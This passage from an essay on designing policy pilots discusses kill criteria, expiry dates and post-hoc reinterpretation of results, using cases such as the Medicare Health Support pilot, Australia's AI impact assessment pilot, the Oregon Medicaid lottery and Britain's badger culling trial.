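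AI pilots that rely on volunteers could go wrong in the same way, though this is a parallel and not a finding, since Wang and Yang studied Chinese local governments, not AI companies or their regulators. Suppose that a fifth of the welfare ministry's agencies keep excellent records on their AI systems, and that outside checkers find 80 per cent of serious faults at those agencies and 40 per cent at the others. If only the agencies with excellent records volunteer, the check will score 80 per cent and pass. Across all agencies it would find 48 per cent, below the ministry's break-even rate of 50.

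No threshold can correct for this, so the ministry also has to decide in advance who takes part and how much effort they may put in. Campbell suggested letting the usual lobbying determine which places are eligible and then drawing lots between matched pairs. The ministry could also limit the checkers' hours and the agencies' help to what it could afford in a national scheme.

### Where fixed criteria do harm

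The motives described so far mostly serve officials. But there are also good reasons to be wary of fixing criteria in advance, and these serve the public.

If organisers apply a criterion too early, they may abandon a good idea. Jowell warned that many policies take time to become established and that a short trial can make them look like failures. When the pilot of individual budgets began, there was no established way to turn a person's needs into a sum of money, and Ettelt and colleagues suggest that the policy may have been too new for a trial. The most demanding kinds of AI audit are at an even earlier stage. Nobody can yet carry them out, so if they had to meet a pass mark today, the result would mainly reflect how new they are.

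The organisers can deal with this by exploring first and testing second. They don't need a pass mark while exploring, but they do need a budget and a deadline for either freezing a version to test or giving up. Without the deadline, they can keep saying it is too early to judge until the money runs out.

AI may also change during the pilot, so that criteria written for one generation of systems have to be applied to the next. Jowell describes a similar problem in a British pilot of the late 1990s, which topped up the earnings of low-paid workers without children. Partway through, the government introduced a national minimum wage, which raised some young workers' pay above the limit for the benefit. An audit method designed for chatbots could also become outdated if developers move on to agents that work unsupervised for days.

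If a pilot's plan no longer makes sense, the organisers should amend it. They can log each amendment with its date, the reason for it and whether the person who proposed it had seen any results. At the end, they can report the outcome under both the old and new criteria. If the scheme passes only under the new ones, they should try it again on fresh cases before adopting it.

A fixed number may stop tracking the risk it stands for, as a compute threshold does when training becomes more efficient, so it is sometimes better to commit to a formula. Under the ministry's break-even formula, a check had to find 50 per cent of faults when q, the share of systems with a serious fault that the agency had missed, was 5 per cent. If agencies improve their own testing during the pilot and q falls to 3 per cent, the required rate rises to 83 per cent, and a check that finds 60 per cent of faults is no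 longer worth its cost. The ministry could publish the formula and its method of estimating q at the start, and calculate the threshold at the end. Whoever estimates q should not know how the checkers scored, or they could adjust the threshold to suit the result.

Participants may also game the indicator once they know what it is. Campbell expected administrators to sabotage any measurement that threatened them personally, so he wanted evaluators to compare policies rather than individual officials' performance. Pilots involving companies need other precautions. The organisers can publish the threshold but keep the test cases secret, choose them at random and replace them each round. They can also add a second indicator that gets worse when someone games the first, such as the number of false alarms.

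Rare disasters are a harder problem. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, and an oversight mechanism would halve that chance. A two-year pilot would have about a 98 per cent chance of passing without a catastrophe if the mechanism does nothing (0.99²) and a 99 per cent chance if it works (0.995²), so two years without one would be almost no evidence that the mechanism works.

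The organisers would have to set criteria for the intermediate steps by which the mechanism is meant to prevent a disaster. They could plant a safety problem and see whether staff notice it, whether the warning reaches someone with the power to stop a release, and whether that person does so. Such criteria give better grounds for closing a scheme than for trusting it. A mechanism that fails this drill is unlikely to prevent a real disaster, but one that passes may still fail in a real case, because the organisers can only plant kinds of fault that someone has imagined.

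### When waiting costs more than a mistake

All of these replies take time, and delay is sometimes the greater danger. Suppose that a duty to report AI incidents would cost $10 million a year and, if it works, would save society $90 million a year after that cost. A one-year pilot would settle whether it works. The government could run the pilot first or adopt the duty now.

Let p be the probability that the duty works. If the government waits and the duty would have worked, it loses $90 million. If it adopts a useless duty, it wastes $10 million a year for T years, until someone gets rid of it. Adopting now is the better bet when 90p is greater than 10T(1 − p), which means:

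p > 10T / (10T + 90)

If a government can remove a useless rule after two years, it should adopt this one now as long as it has more than an 18 per cent chance of working. If useless rules tend to survive for ten years, that chance must exceed 53 per cent. Anyone who wants to act on weak evidence therefore has a strong reason to support a kill criterion and an expiry date, because they shorten the time a useless rule survives (T) and so reduce the evidence the government needs before acting.

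The more a mechanism costs relative to going without it, the surer a government should be that it works before adopting it without a pilot. If the mechanism costs $90 million a year and going without it costs only $10 million, the government should be at least 95 per cent sure, even if it could remove a useless mechanism after two years.

The calculation is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants a scheme can justify it by imagining a large enough disaster. Officials should publish their estimates before the debate is over, so that others can challenge them. The calculation also treats adoption and testing as alternatives, but governments can do both. Campbell wanted them to introduce reforms in stages, in random order, and to keep evaluating a policy after adopting it everywhere.

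An expiry date can also end a useful safeguard if legislators are deadlocked when the date arrives. Where a gap in protection would be dangerous, they could let the scheme continue in a reduced form for a fixed period to give themselves time to vote.

Governments are right not to set a pass mark while they are still inventing a mechanism, or when no affordable test could tell a good one from a bad one. In both cases, they should still name the date of the decision and the person who will make it.

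### A pilot that the law brought to an end

In 2003, the US Congress wrote criteria for a pilot into law. Under the pilot, Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, would pay private firms to support patients with heart failure or diabetes. Nurses and health coaches would contact the patients between doctor's visits to try to keep them out of hospital.

The law, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *Chronic Care Improvement*, required the health secretary to expand any programme that an independent evaluation found had met certain conditions. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), explained in *Completion of Phase I of Medicare Health Support Program FAQs* (2008) that a programme had to improve clinical care, improve patients' satisfaction and meet a savings target. Unless it did all three, CMS had no authority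 to start a second phase, and the law did not let the agency extend the first phase beyond three years, so the programme would end.

Eight firms started work in 2005 and 2006, and patients were randomly assigned to the programme or a comparison group. In January 2008, CMS's *Completion of Phase I of Medicare Health Support Program* (2008) announced that the first phase would end because its three years were running out, and that early results did not meet the law's conditions. The agency had paid about $360 million in fees, but the patients' medical claims had hardly fallen. To break even, the five remaining firms would have had to cut those claims by 20 to 40 per cent for the rest of the pilot.

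In April 2008, some of the firms wanted Congress to keep the scheme going, according to *Medicare disease-management pilot faces closure over costs* (Glendinning, 2008). More than 300 doctors who had taken part wrote to lawmakers that their patients were better informed and less likely to end up in hospital. Two senators, one from each party, also supported keeping the scheme. Some of the complaints had substance. Firms argued that the agency had enrolled people who were too ill to benefit, and at one firm half of the original 20,000 patients had left Medicare within three years, most of them because they had died.

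Such a coalition might well have won a quiet extension from the agency if there had been no expiry date. Because there was one, the scheme's critics only had to wait for it to lapse, while its supporters had to get a new law through Congress.

The agency did relax the target in its contracts with the firms, which originally required savings of 5 per cent after fees. In December 2007, when the results were bad, it agreed to the firms' request to lower the target to budget neutrality, meaning that the programme should at least pay for itself. It could not go lower, because the statute required at least budget neutrality.

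An earlier amendment was easier to defend than the lower target, which only made the test easier to pass. Costs in the two groups had diverged between the random draw and the start of the programme, mostly because some very expensive patients had died, and the agency adjusted its figures for this. The programme could not have caused a difference that arose before it began, so the adjustment made the comparison fairer.

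This is a single case, and it concerned something governments are good at counting. A legislature would find it harder to write a comparable condition for AI safety, though it could write one for the share of planted faults that auditors find.

### A looser rule

Congress chose a more flexible design when it created Medicare's Innovation Center, which tests new ways of paying for health care. The statute, in the Social Security Administration's *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation*, leaves room to explore by not requiring a new payment model to be budget neutral at first. Once testing has begun, the health secretary must "terminate or modify" the model unless the secretary determines that it is likely to improve care without raising spending, cut spending without harming care, or improve care and cut spending. Medicare's chief actuary must certify the spending portion of that determination.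 A model can be expanded only if the actuary also certifies that expansion would not raise net spending, which in effect gives the actuary a veto.

The words "or modify" let the secretary change a model instead of ending it. The statute sets no date for the decision, and it bars the courts from reviewing whether the secretary should have ended a model. A model that loses money can therefore stay in the amber zone for years while officials adjust it.

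According to Mintz (2025), a law firm, Congress's budget analysts estimated that the center's activities raised Medicare spending by $5.4 billion, or 0.1 per cent, between 2011 and 2020. That doesn't prove the rule failed, because experiments cost money and the lessons may be useful elsewhere. The estimate also leaves out a permanent programme that drew on the center's tests and that the same analysts credited with small savings.

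The center's recent closures are more revealing. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments Regarding New and Existing Payment Models* (2025) describes four models that the center decided in March 2025 to end early:

| Model | Evidence at the time | Ending early by |
|---|---|---|
| Primary Care First | Spending up 1.3%, no fewer hospital stays | 1 year |
| Kidney treatment model | No difference in spending or in the growth of home dialysis | 1½ years |
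| Maryland's model for total costs | Net savings of $689 million, fewer readmissions | 1 year |
| Making Care Primary | No interim evaluation available | 9 years |

The first two closures fit the statute's criteria. The third may have happened because Maryland was due to move to a successor model. The fourth model had been running for about eight months. The agency estimated that these and related changes would save $750 million but did not publish its method. The law lets officials end a pilot, but outsiders can't always tell whether they did so because of its results.

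### Which commitments hold?

Governments can combine several devices to make a commitment harder to escape. The evidence for most of them is thin.

| Device | How it is meant to work | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry by default | The scheme ends unless someone renews it | The Medicare pilot, where the agency kept to the three-year limit despite lobbying | A useful safeguard can lapse too |
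| Independent evaluator | Officials do not mark their own work | All three English pilots had one, and a minister still announced a roll-out before the results | No power over the decision |
| Published protocol | Outsiders can see when the criteria change | Studies of medicine and economics suggest that detailed plans help, but researchers often depart from them | Somebody has to check |
| Duty to explain departures | Officials have to defend a change in public | Medical researchers under such a duty often left changes undeclared | Nobody may be able to reject a poor explanation |
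| Funding in stages | Later money depends on earlier results | Anecdotes from the Medicare and British pilots | The funder may lose interest |

None of these studies compares similar government pilots with and without a given device, so they can't show how much difference any device makes.

Appointing an independent evaluator is the most popular way for governments to bind themselves, but it is one of the weakest unless the evaluator has further powers. In the English pilot for older people, officials renegotiated the study's design after choosing the evaluators. The Innovation Center's actuary has more power, because the center cannot expand a model without the actuary's certificate. An AI ministry could give its evaluator the same power by barring the national scheme until the evaluator signs a statement that the checkers found enough of the planted faults.

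Staged funding can end a failing pilot quickly, since participants may leave once they see they won't be paid. In the Medicare pilot, the firms' payment depended on the savings they achieved, and one firm withdrew after 16 months. Its chief executive blamed the mix of patients and complained that the agency's patient data came too late. The pilot also loses the results of firms that leave early, so the organisers have to decide beforehand how to count those firms.

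The funder also has to stay interested. At the 2013 seminar, Ettelt reported that the British Treasury had been keenly interested in the health pilots at first but showed no sign of sustained engagement with their findings. The Innovation Center, by contrast, receives $10 billion from Congress every ten years whatever its models achieve.

Expiry by default is the device that depends least on other people, because it works even if no one reads the evaluation. It doesn't always need a statute. The insurance regulators could have written into their plan that the questionnaire would lapse at the end of the year unless members had seen the pilot's results and voted to keep it. They could still have amended the plan later, as CMS amended its contracts, but only in public.

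## How are unclear results reinterpreted afterwards?

In late 2024, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) piloted an impact assessment for AI in 21 government agencies. It received 23 survey responses, and nobody completed the full assessment. The DTA then recommended making assessment compulsory, but it saw no strong evidence for central oversight of high-risk systems. Both conclusions are defensible, but the DTA had set no threshold for either, so it could treat thin data as enough to justify compulsory assessment but not central oversight.

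### Australia's impact assessment

The tool was a form with 11 sections. In the first three, an official described the planned use of AI, its benefits and its main risks. If the official rated every risk low, a senior executive could sign the form and end the assessment there. Any medium or high rating required the other eight sections, which covered subjects such as fairness, privacy and legal review.

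In its announcement, *DTA pilots new AI assurance framework* (2024), the Digital Transformation Agency promised that the evidence would "inform" its advice to government. *Context, data and rationale*, a chapter of the agency's final report, lists the pilot's five objectives, none of which included a number. The agency wanted to test whether the form helped officials identify and reduce risks, to refine it, to find gaps in it, and to make more people aware of it. It also wanted evidence on whether to make the form mandatory and whether high-risk uses needed central oversight.

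| What the pilot produced | Number |
|---|---|
| Assessments that agencies reported | 43 |
| Ended after the first three sections | 22 |
| Went further | 14 |
| Type not stated | 7 |
| Completed every section of the full form | 0 |
| Completed the legal review | 0 |
| Rated high-risk | 2 |
| Survey responses | 23, from 16 agencies |

The pilot was short, planned for two months and extended to three. Legal teams usually need several weeks to give advice, and some would have had to hire outside lawyers. The agencies that took part were also volunteers with more urgent work to do.

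The first of the key insights in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* is that close to two-thirds of respondents said the form helped them identify risks that existing processes would have missed. That was about 15 of 23 responses. Even if the 23 were a random sample of officials, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 45 to 81 per cent, so the true share could be a minority or a large majority. They were not a random sample. All came from volunteers, some agencies sent several responses, others combined several assessments in one, and 13 of the 23 covered only the short version of the form. (Another table in the report gives 68 per cent instead of 65. The likely explanation is that it leaves out one blank answer, since 15 of 22 is 68 per cent.)

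The main weakness was that officials were judging their own work, and a larger survey would not have fixed that. The agency studied how people completed the form, not what they wrote in it, and few shared their answers. Nobody checked whether the extra risks were serious, or how many serious risks the officials had missed.

The same survey could support opposite conclusions, much like the results from Sierra Leone's villages. A supporter could cite the 15 responses that reported new risks and the nine that reported a change to the project as a result. A sceptic could cite the 11 that reported no change and the 15 that called their agency's existing governance structure sufficient for the system in question. These answers are compatible, because a capable board can still overlook a risk, but the agency had not said which question would count most. It also reported that more than half of respondents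 said the form helped them manage risks that existing processes would not have, when the 11 who said so were at most half.

### One pilot, two standards of evidence

The Digital Transformation Agency reasoned that the pilot gave no strong support for central oversight because agencies had reported only two high-risk cases. Two of 43 cases is about 5 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1 to 15 per cent. If the government had 1,000 uses of AI, between about 13 and 155 of them could be high-risk.

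The pilot may also have found few high-risk cases because officials missed risks, which is a problem a central body would be meant to solve. In feedback published by the Digital Transformation Agency, less experienced officials tended to underrate or overlook risks they didn't know about, and the agency listed this among the possible reasons for the small number of full assessments. If officials were rating risky systems as low-risk, outside review would be more valuable, even though the pilot would still have reported very few high-risk cases. The pilot also could not show how well agencies handle the high-risk systems they do recognise, because none of the full assessments was completed. It therefore provided no evidence for or against central oversight. The agency left the question open and suggested returning to it if high-risk uses became more common.

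The report also lists the pilot's limits, including the short timetable, the small pool of participants, the missing surveys and the conflicting feedback, and specifies which parts of the form nobody had tried. But when the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced the report in a press release on 17 November, it described the form as a "strong foundation" and mentioned none of these limits.

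The recommendation to make assessment compulsory rests on better grounds than the survey. No rule required agencies to assess individual uses of AI, and the agency found that those already using AI governed it inconsistently and sometimes incompletely. Others were holding back from using it because they had no agreed way to show that a system was safe. A common requirement could help with both problems, and it looked fairly quick to meet, since nearly 90 per cent of responses said the form took five working days or less to fill in. The agency also proposed letting departments fit the assessment into their existing processes. These are sensible reasons for a common minimum standard, but they aren't evidence that this particular form identifies the risks that matter.

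The reasons given for the recommendation would have been just as good if only a third of respondents had reported finding new risks. Some of those reasons came from the pilot's interviews, so the pilot was not wasted, but it is hard to think of a survey result that would have changed the recommendation. If the agency thought consistency was reason enough, it could have said at the start that it favoured a compulsory form and was running the pilot to improve it.

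The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published the new policy on 1 December 2025, two weeks after the report. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing new uses of AI that fall within the policy's scope, and under the DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* they have until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones. They must finish each assessment before deploying the system. The DTA had rewritten the assessment form in response to the pilot. It now has 12 sections, and officials must rate risks before allowing for any safeguards. This should reduce overly optimistic ratings, but the agencies in the pilot had tried an earlier version of the form.

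The government went ahead with central oversight too. In November 2025, the same month the pilot report found no strong evidence for such a mechanism, finance minister Katy Gallagher announced a committee to review high-risk uses (iTnews, *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee*, 2025). The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the committee's six members in June. They give non-binding advice on new systems that remain high-risk after safeguards, on especially sensitive or novel ones, and on serious incidents. A Department of Finance briefing puts the budget for the committee and other AI governance work at A$7.7 million over four years. Advice without a veto is a mild form of oversight and may well be worth the money. But the government adopted both measures, although the pilot report had reached a different conclusion about each.

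Two rules could have made the pilot more useful for these decisions. Under the first, if fewer than, say, ten full assessments were completed, the agency would draw no conclusion about the full form and would run it for another three months. The second would add a small planted-fault test, in which officials would rate 20 written descriptions of AI systems, ten of which an expert panel had already judged high-risk. If the officials rated more than three of those ten as low-risk, the agency would recommend outside review. The test would have taken an afternoon and wouldn't have depended on how many risky systems the volunteers had.

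### Oregon's health insurance lottery

A larger sample and a better design don't prevent such arguments. In 2008, Oregon had a limited number of new places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. It drew about 30,000 names by lottery from a waiting list of almost 90,000. In *The Oregon Experiment*, Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (2013) compared winners with losers about two years later, using interviews, blood-pressure readings and blood samples from 12,229 people around Portland. They had publicly archived plans for nearly all of their analyses in advance.

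Many winners never enrolled, and some losers got Medicaid in other ways, so winning raised the chance of coverage by only 24 percentage points. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference in outcomes between winners and losers by about four to estimate the effect of coverage itself.

| Outcome | Lottery losers | Estimated effect of coverage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated blood pressure | 16.3% | 1.3 points lower | 7.2 lower to 4.5 higher |
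| Blood sugar in the diabetic range | 5.1% | 0.9 points lower | 4.4 lower to 2.6 higher |
| Signs of depression | 30.0% | 9.2 points lower | 16.7 to 1.6 lower |
| Medical bills above 30% of income | 5.5% | 4.5 points lower | 8.3 to 0.7 lower |
| Yearly spending on medical care | $3,257 | $1,172 higher | $199 to $2,144 higher |

The Oregon study's results appeared in May 2013, when American states were deciding whether to expand Medicaid under President Obama's health law. In Downsizing Government's *Oregon Study Throws a Stop Sign in Front of ObamaCare’s Medicaid Expansion* (2013), Michael Cannon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called them a huge "STOP" sign for the expansion. He argued that the best study available had found no improvement in physical health, and that there were probably cheaper ways to relieve depression and financial strain. He saw "absolutely no warrant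 to expand Medicaid at all."

The health-policy bloggers Aaron Carroll and Austin Frakt supported the expansion. In *Oregon and Medicaid and Evidence and CHILL, PEOPLE!*, they replied that a result can fail to reach statistical significance because the study is too small. They regarded less depression and far fewer ruinous bills as real benefits, and complained that nobody demands a randomised trial to prove that private insurance works.

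The supporters had the better statistical case on blood pressure. The Incidental Economist's *More Medicaid study power calculations (our rejected NEJM letter)* points out that the data were compatible with anything from a 44 per cent fall in the share of people with elevated blood pressure to a 28 per cent rise. The range was this wide, even with 12,229 people in the study, because coverage differed by only about 24 percentage points between winners and losers. Any effect of insurance therefore shows up in the comparison at about a quarter of its true size, while the random variation stays the same. This made the study roughly as precise as one of 710 people (12,229 × 0.241²) in which every winner had coverage and no loser did. Mother Jones' *Final Ultrawonky Stat Geek Analysis of the Oregon Medicaid Study* reports Frakt's calculation that, for diabetes, the researchers would have needed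 a sample at least 23 times as large.

But Carroll and Frakt weren't consistent about results that could be due to chance. They noted that colonoscopies among people over 50 rose from 10.4 to 14.6 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and asked whether that was a failure. They didn't mention that flu vaccinations in the same age group fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was also not significant.

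Cannon was right that the study had found no improvement in physical health, and the data did exclude some large improvements. Baicker and colleagues combined age, cholesterol, blood pressure and other factors into a predicted ten-year risk of heart disease, and could rule out a fall of more than 20 per cent. The research team's summary, NBER's *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, adds that the data exclude the falls of 6 to 9 points in diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two readings) that earlier, non-randomised studies had found. But Cannon treated smaller benefits as ruled out too, which this evidence does not support. He acknowledged that the study was too small to detect an effect on deaths, and counted that as another reason not to expand Medicaid.

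### What a threshold could have settled in Oregon

The analysis plan protected the researchers from the charge of choosing their outcomes after seeing the results, and neither Cannon nor Carroll and Frakt made that charge. The plan did not specify what result would justify expanding Medicaid, which was for legislators to decide. If a state legislature had required a fall of at least 20 per cent in the predicted risk of heart disease, Medicaid would have failed, because the estimate was a fall of about 3 per cent, with an interval from a 19 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the result would have been unclear.

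A calculation before the study could also have shown that some tests had very little chance of detecting an effect. Coverage raised the use of diabetes medication by 5.4 percentage points. Since the drugs typically lower a standard measure of blood sugar by one point, the expected fall across the whole group was only about 0.05 points, while the study's margin of error was about 0.1 points either way. Legislators who knew this would have had no reason to make blood sugar a stopping criterion, and the lack of a significant improvement would not have counted against the coverage.

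The rest of the disagreement concerns what health insurance is for. People who accept every number in the table can still call the result disappointing if they think Medicaid should mainly improve physical health, or a success if they think it should mainly protect people from large bills. The two sides also disagreed about who has to prove what. A legislature could have settled these questions for its own purposes by ranking the outcomes and naming the most it would pay for each, but that would have been a political choice, and its opponents could reasonably have made another. By contrast, Cannon's claim that cheaper programmes could reduce depression as much could be tested.

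### Britain's badger trial

Both sides in Oregon accepted the estimates, but in a British dispute over badgers, scientists are still arguing about the estimates themselves two decades after the experiment ended.

Badgers carry bovine tuberculosis, and governments have killed them since the 1970s to protect cattle. After years of inconclusive expert reviews, the agriculture ministry commissioned a randomised trial, which ran from 1998 to 2005 and cost about £49 million. *Spatial Targeting for Bovine Tuberculosis Control* describes the design. The organisers chose 30 areas of about 100 square kilometres each, all with a high risk of tuberculosis in cattle, and divided them into ten groups of three. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to roughly yearly culls across all the land they could access, one to local culls after outbreaks in cattle, and one to no culling. The local culling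 was never completed.

The main results, published in 2006, showed that widespread culling had reduced confirmed outbreaks in cattle by about 19 per cent inside the culled areas. But outbreaks seemed to rise on neighbouring land. The usual explanation is that culling disturbs the surviving badgers, which then roam further and spread the disease.

Whether that adds up to success depends partly on the size of the culled area. If outbreaks become more common within 2 kilometres of a circular culled area of 100 square kilometres, the affected belt covers about 83 square kilometres. Assuming cattle herds and outbreaks are spread evenly, a 23 per cent rise in the belt cancels a 19 per cent fall inside the culled area. Around a culled area of 400 square kilometres, the belt is smaller relative to the centre, so outbreaks there would have to rise by 49 per cent to cancel the same fall. Two people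 could therefore accept the trial's findings and still give opposite advice, if one has small culls in mind and the other large ones.

The government received conflicting advice. In 2007, the independent scientists who had overseen the trial concluded that culling could not meaningfully help control the disease in British cattle. The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, reviewed the evidence the same year and concluded that culling could help where the disease was common and persistent. Ministers first decided against a cull, but a later government began licensed culls in England in 2013.

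*Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle* later reanalysed the trial's data and found no effect even inside the culled areas. Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024) then tried a range of statistical models in *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling Trial*. The models that fitted well gave a probability of between 91.2 and 99.5 per cent that culling had helped inside those areas. In a companion paper, Mills and colleagues found that culling had probably increased outbreaks in neighbouring areas during the trial. Woodroffe and Donnelly had helped oversee the original trial, so they knew the data well and also had a reputation to defend.

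Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025) were not persuaded, and in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial* they object to two choices in particular. The first is counting only "confirmed" outbreaks, in which a vet or laboratory finds signs of the disease after the animal's death, even though a positive skin test also leads to restrictions on the farm. The second is analysing the number of outbreaks instead of the rate per herd. For example, if an unculled area has 20 outbreaks among 100 herds and a culled one has 18 among 80, the culled area has fewer outbreaks but a higher rate. Statisticians can adjust a count for the number of herds, but the result then depends on how they do it. With only ten culled and ten unculled areas to compare, such choices can determine whether the analysis finds an effect.

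### What a threshold could have settled for badgers

Before the first cull, the ministry could have published a criterion such as: "We will adopt widespread culling if it reduces all outbreaks per herd, counted across the culled area and the surrounding 2 kilometres, by at least 15 per cent." That would have fixed the outcome, the unit and the treatment of neighbouring land, so a 19 per cent reduction in the centre alone could not have counted as success. A full analysis plan could also have specified the statistical model, though critics would still have been entitled to say that the scientists had chosen the wrong one.

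The threshold of 15 per cent would have been controversial, because it sets how many outbreaks a cull must prevent to justify killing badgers. According to *Wild Animal Tuberculosis*, a review of the conflict, the ministry's early policy of gassing badgers with hydrogen cyanide caused such concern for their welfare that it led to a series of official reports. A farmer who could lose a herd might accept a cull that prevents one outbreak in 20, while someone who thinks killing healthy wild animals is wrong would reject a cull that prevents half of them. The trial could still have informed people with views between these two, but no result could change the second person's mind, and it would have been useful to find that out before spending £49 million.

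### When is a second reading legitimate?

The same few moves recur in these disputes, and each has a legitimate use.

| Move | An example | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the outcome | Counting all outbreaks among cattle instead of confirmed ones | The first measure was faulty, and the analyst gives the result under both |
| Swapping programme success for process success | Citing clear questions and helpful guidance as signs that Australia's form works | The pilot's stated purpose was to improve the process |
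| Blaming delivery | Attributing Medicaid's weak results to the wider health system | Records made during the pilot show what went wrong, and a full scheme could afford to fix it |
| Calling the trial too small | Carroll and Frakt on blood pressure | The confidence interval includes a worthwhile effect |
| Treating absence of evidence as failure | Cannon on physical health | The data rule out a worthwhile effect, or the organisers had put the burden of proof on the scheme beforehand |
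| Extending the pilot | Cannon's suggestion of larger experiments in other states | The new data could change the decision, and there is a final date |

Blaming a disappointing result on poor delivery is hard to judge because the explanation is so often partly true. Zeke Emanuel, a former health adviser to Obama, called the Oregon results disappointing and said that "we also need to fix the system" (quoted in The Week's *Does Oregon's Medicaid experiment discredit ObamaCare?*). He was partly right, because an insured person still has to find a doctor, get a correct diagnosis, receive the right drug and take it, and Baicker and colleagues list these as steps where the benefit could be lost. But expanding Medicaid would put more people into that same system.

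The example of the welfare ministry's outside checkers shows how to separate the two questions. Suppose the checkers find 9 of the 20 planted faults, and find nothing in five systems for which the agency never sent the documents. When they had the documents, they found 9 of 15 faults, or 60 per cent, which is the right figure for judging their skill. If agencies would be just as slow to send documents in a national scheme, the right figure for the adoption decision is 45 per cent, which is below the ministry's break-even rate. The ministry can use the higher figure for that decision only if it also adopts a measure that would get the documents sent, such as refusing to let an agency switch on a system until the checkers have the files.

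People rarely complain that a trial was too small when they like its result. A fair test of anyone who raises this objection is whether they would have raised it about an equally uncertain success. If the Australian agency considers two high-risk cases too few to support a committee, it should be almost as reluctant to lead its findings with 15 favourable survey responses.

Extending a pilot can also produce a false success, because each extra round or extra look at the data gives the mechanism another chance to pass by luck. Across five separate pilots, each tested at the conventional 5 per cent significance level, a mechanism that does nothing has about a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95⁵). Australia's extra month doesn't raise this concern, because the agency was short of data and wasn't waiting for a threshold to be met. An extension is easiest to defend when the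 organisers set the condition for it in advance, as in the rule about ten completed assessments.

One easy precaution is to ask a mechanism's supporters and opponents, before the pilot starts, to list what would lead them to discount its result. A supporter might write that the pilot won't count if fewer than half of the agencies hand over their documents. If that happens, the organisers should consider the objection. An objection first raised after a bad result may still be right, but the organisers have good reason to ask for more evidence before accepting it.

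### How officials read evidence

Experiments suggest that much reinterpretation is sincere, though some is cynical. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues ran survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The politicians saw user satisfaction figures for two providers of a service and were asked which had done better. Some saw neutral labels, while others were told that one provider was public and the other private. When told this, politicians who favoured private provision were more likely to misread figures that favoured the public provider, and those who favoured public provision made the opposite mistake. The researchers expected more evidence to weaken this bias, but prior attitudes mattered more when the politicians received more evidence.

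The politicians were reading simple figures with a correct answer, whereas a real pilot report is far more open to interpretation, so adding more charts to an ambiguous report may give each side more evidence for its own view. The neutral labels suggest a partial remedy. A ministry could label the results "group A" and "group B" and have its decision-makers write down which group did better, and whether the difference is large enough to act on, before they learn which group had the audit. This wouldn't work where the audited group is obvious from the numbers, but it would suit a comparison of overlooked problems in two sets of contracts.

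In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied how people revise their expectations of a programme after seeing evaluation results. Their participants included policymakers, practitioners and researchers at workshops run by development banks. They found that people changed their minds more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse, and paid too little attention to the width of confidence intervals. Together these biases favour small pilots with flattering results. An official who reads "close to two-thirds" will probably not picture a range from 45 to 81 per cent, even if it is printed alongside, and may discount a disappointing figure from an equally small survey.

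Setting a threshold that accounts for the interval could help, because people would decide how to weigh the uncertainty before they know whether the results are good or bad. Neither experiment tested this, so it remains a plausible guess.

Organisations often do not act even on clear evidence. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. The trials tested small changes to how a city communicates with residents, such as the wording of a letter. The cities later adopted a tested change in only 27 per cent of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict adoption. The most important factor was whether the city was already sending the letter or message before the trial. Cities adopted changes to existing communications 67 per cent of the time, compared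 with 12 per cent when the trial had introduced a new communication.

The researchers' main explanation is organisational inertia. Once a city has improved an annual letter, the new version goes out the next year without a new decision, whereas an entirely new letter needs someone to own it, pay for it and remember to send it. The trials concerned cheap, uncontroversial changes, so the figures may not apply to AI audits. But they suggest that a pilot's decision rule should include the practical arrangements for each result. Australian agencies were already due to build the form into their approval processes, so continuing it would have been easy. Withdrawing it would have needed an owner, a date and a plan for what agencies should use instead.
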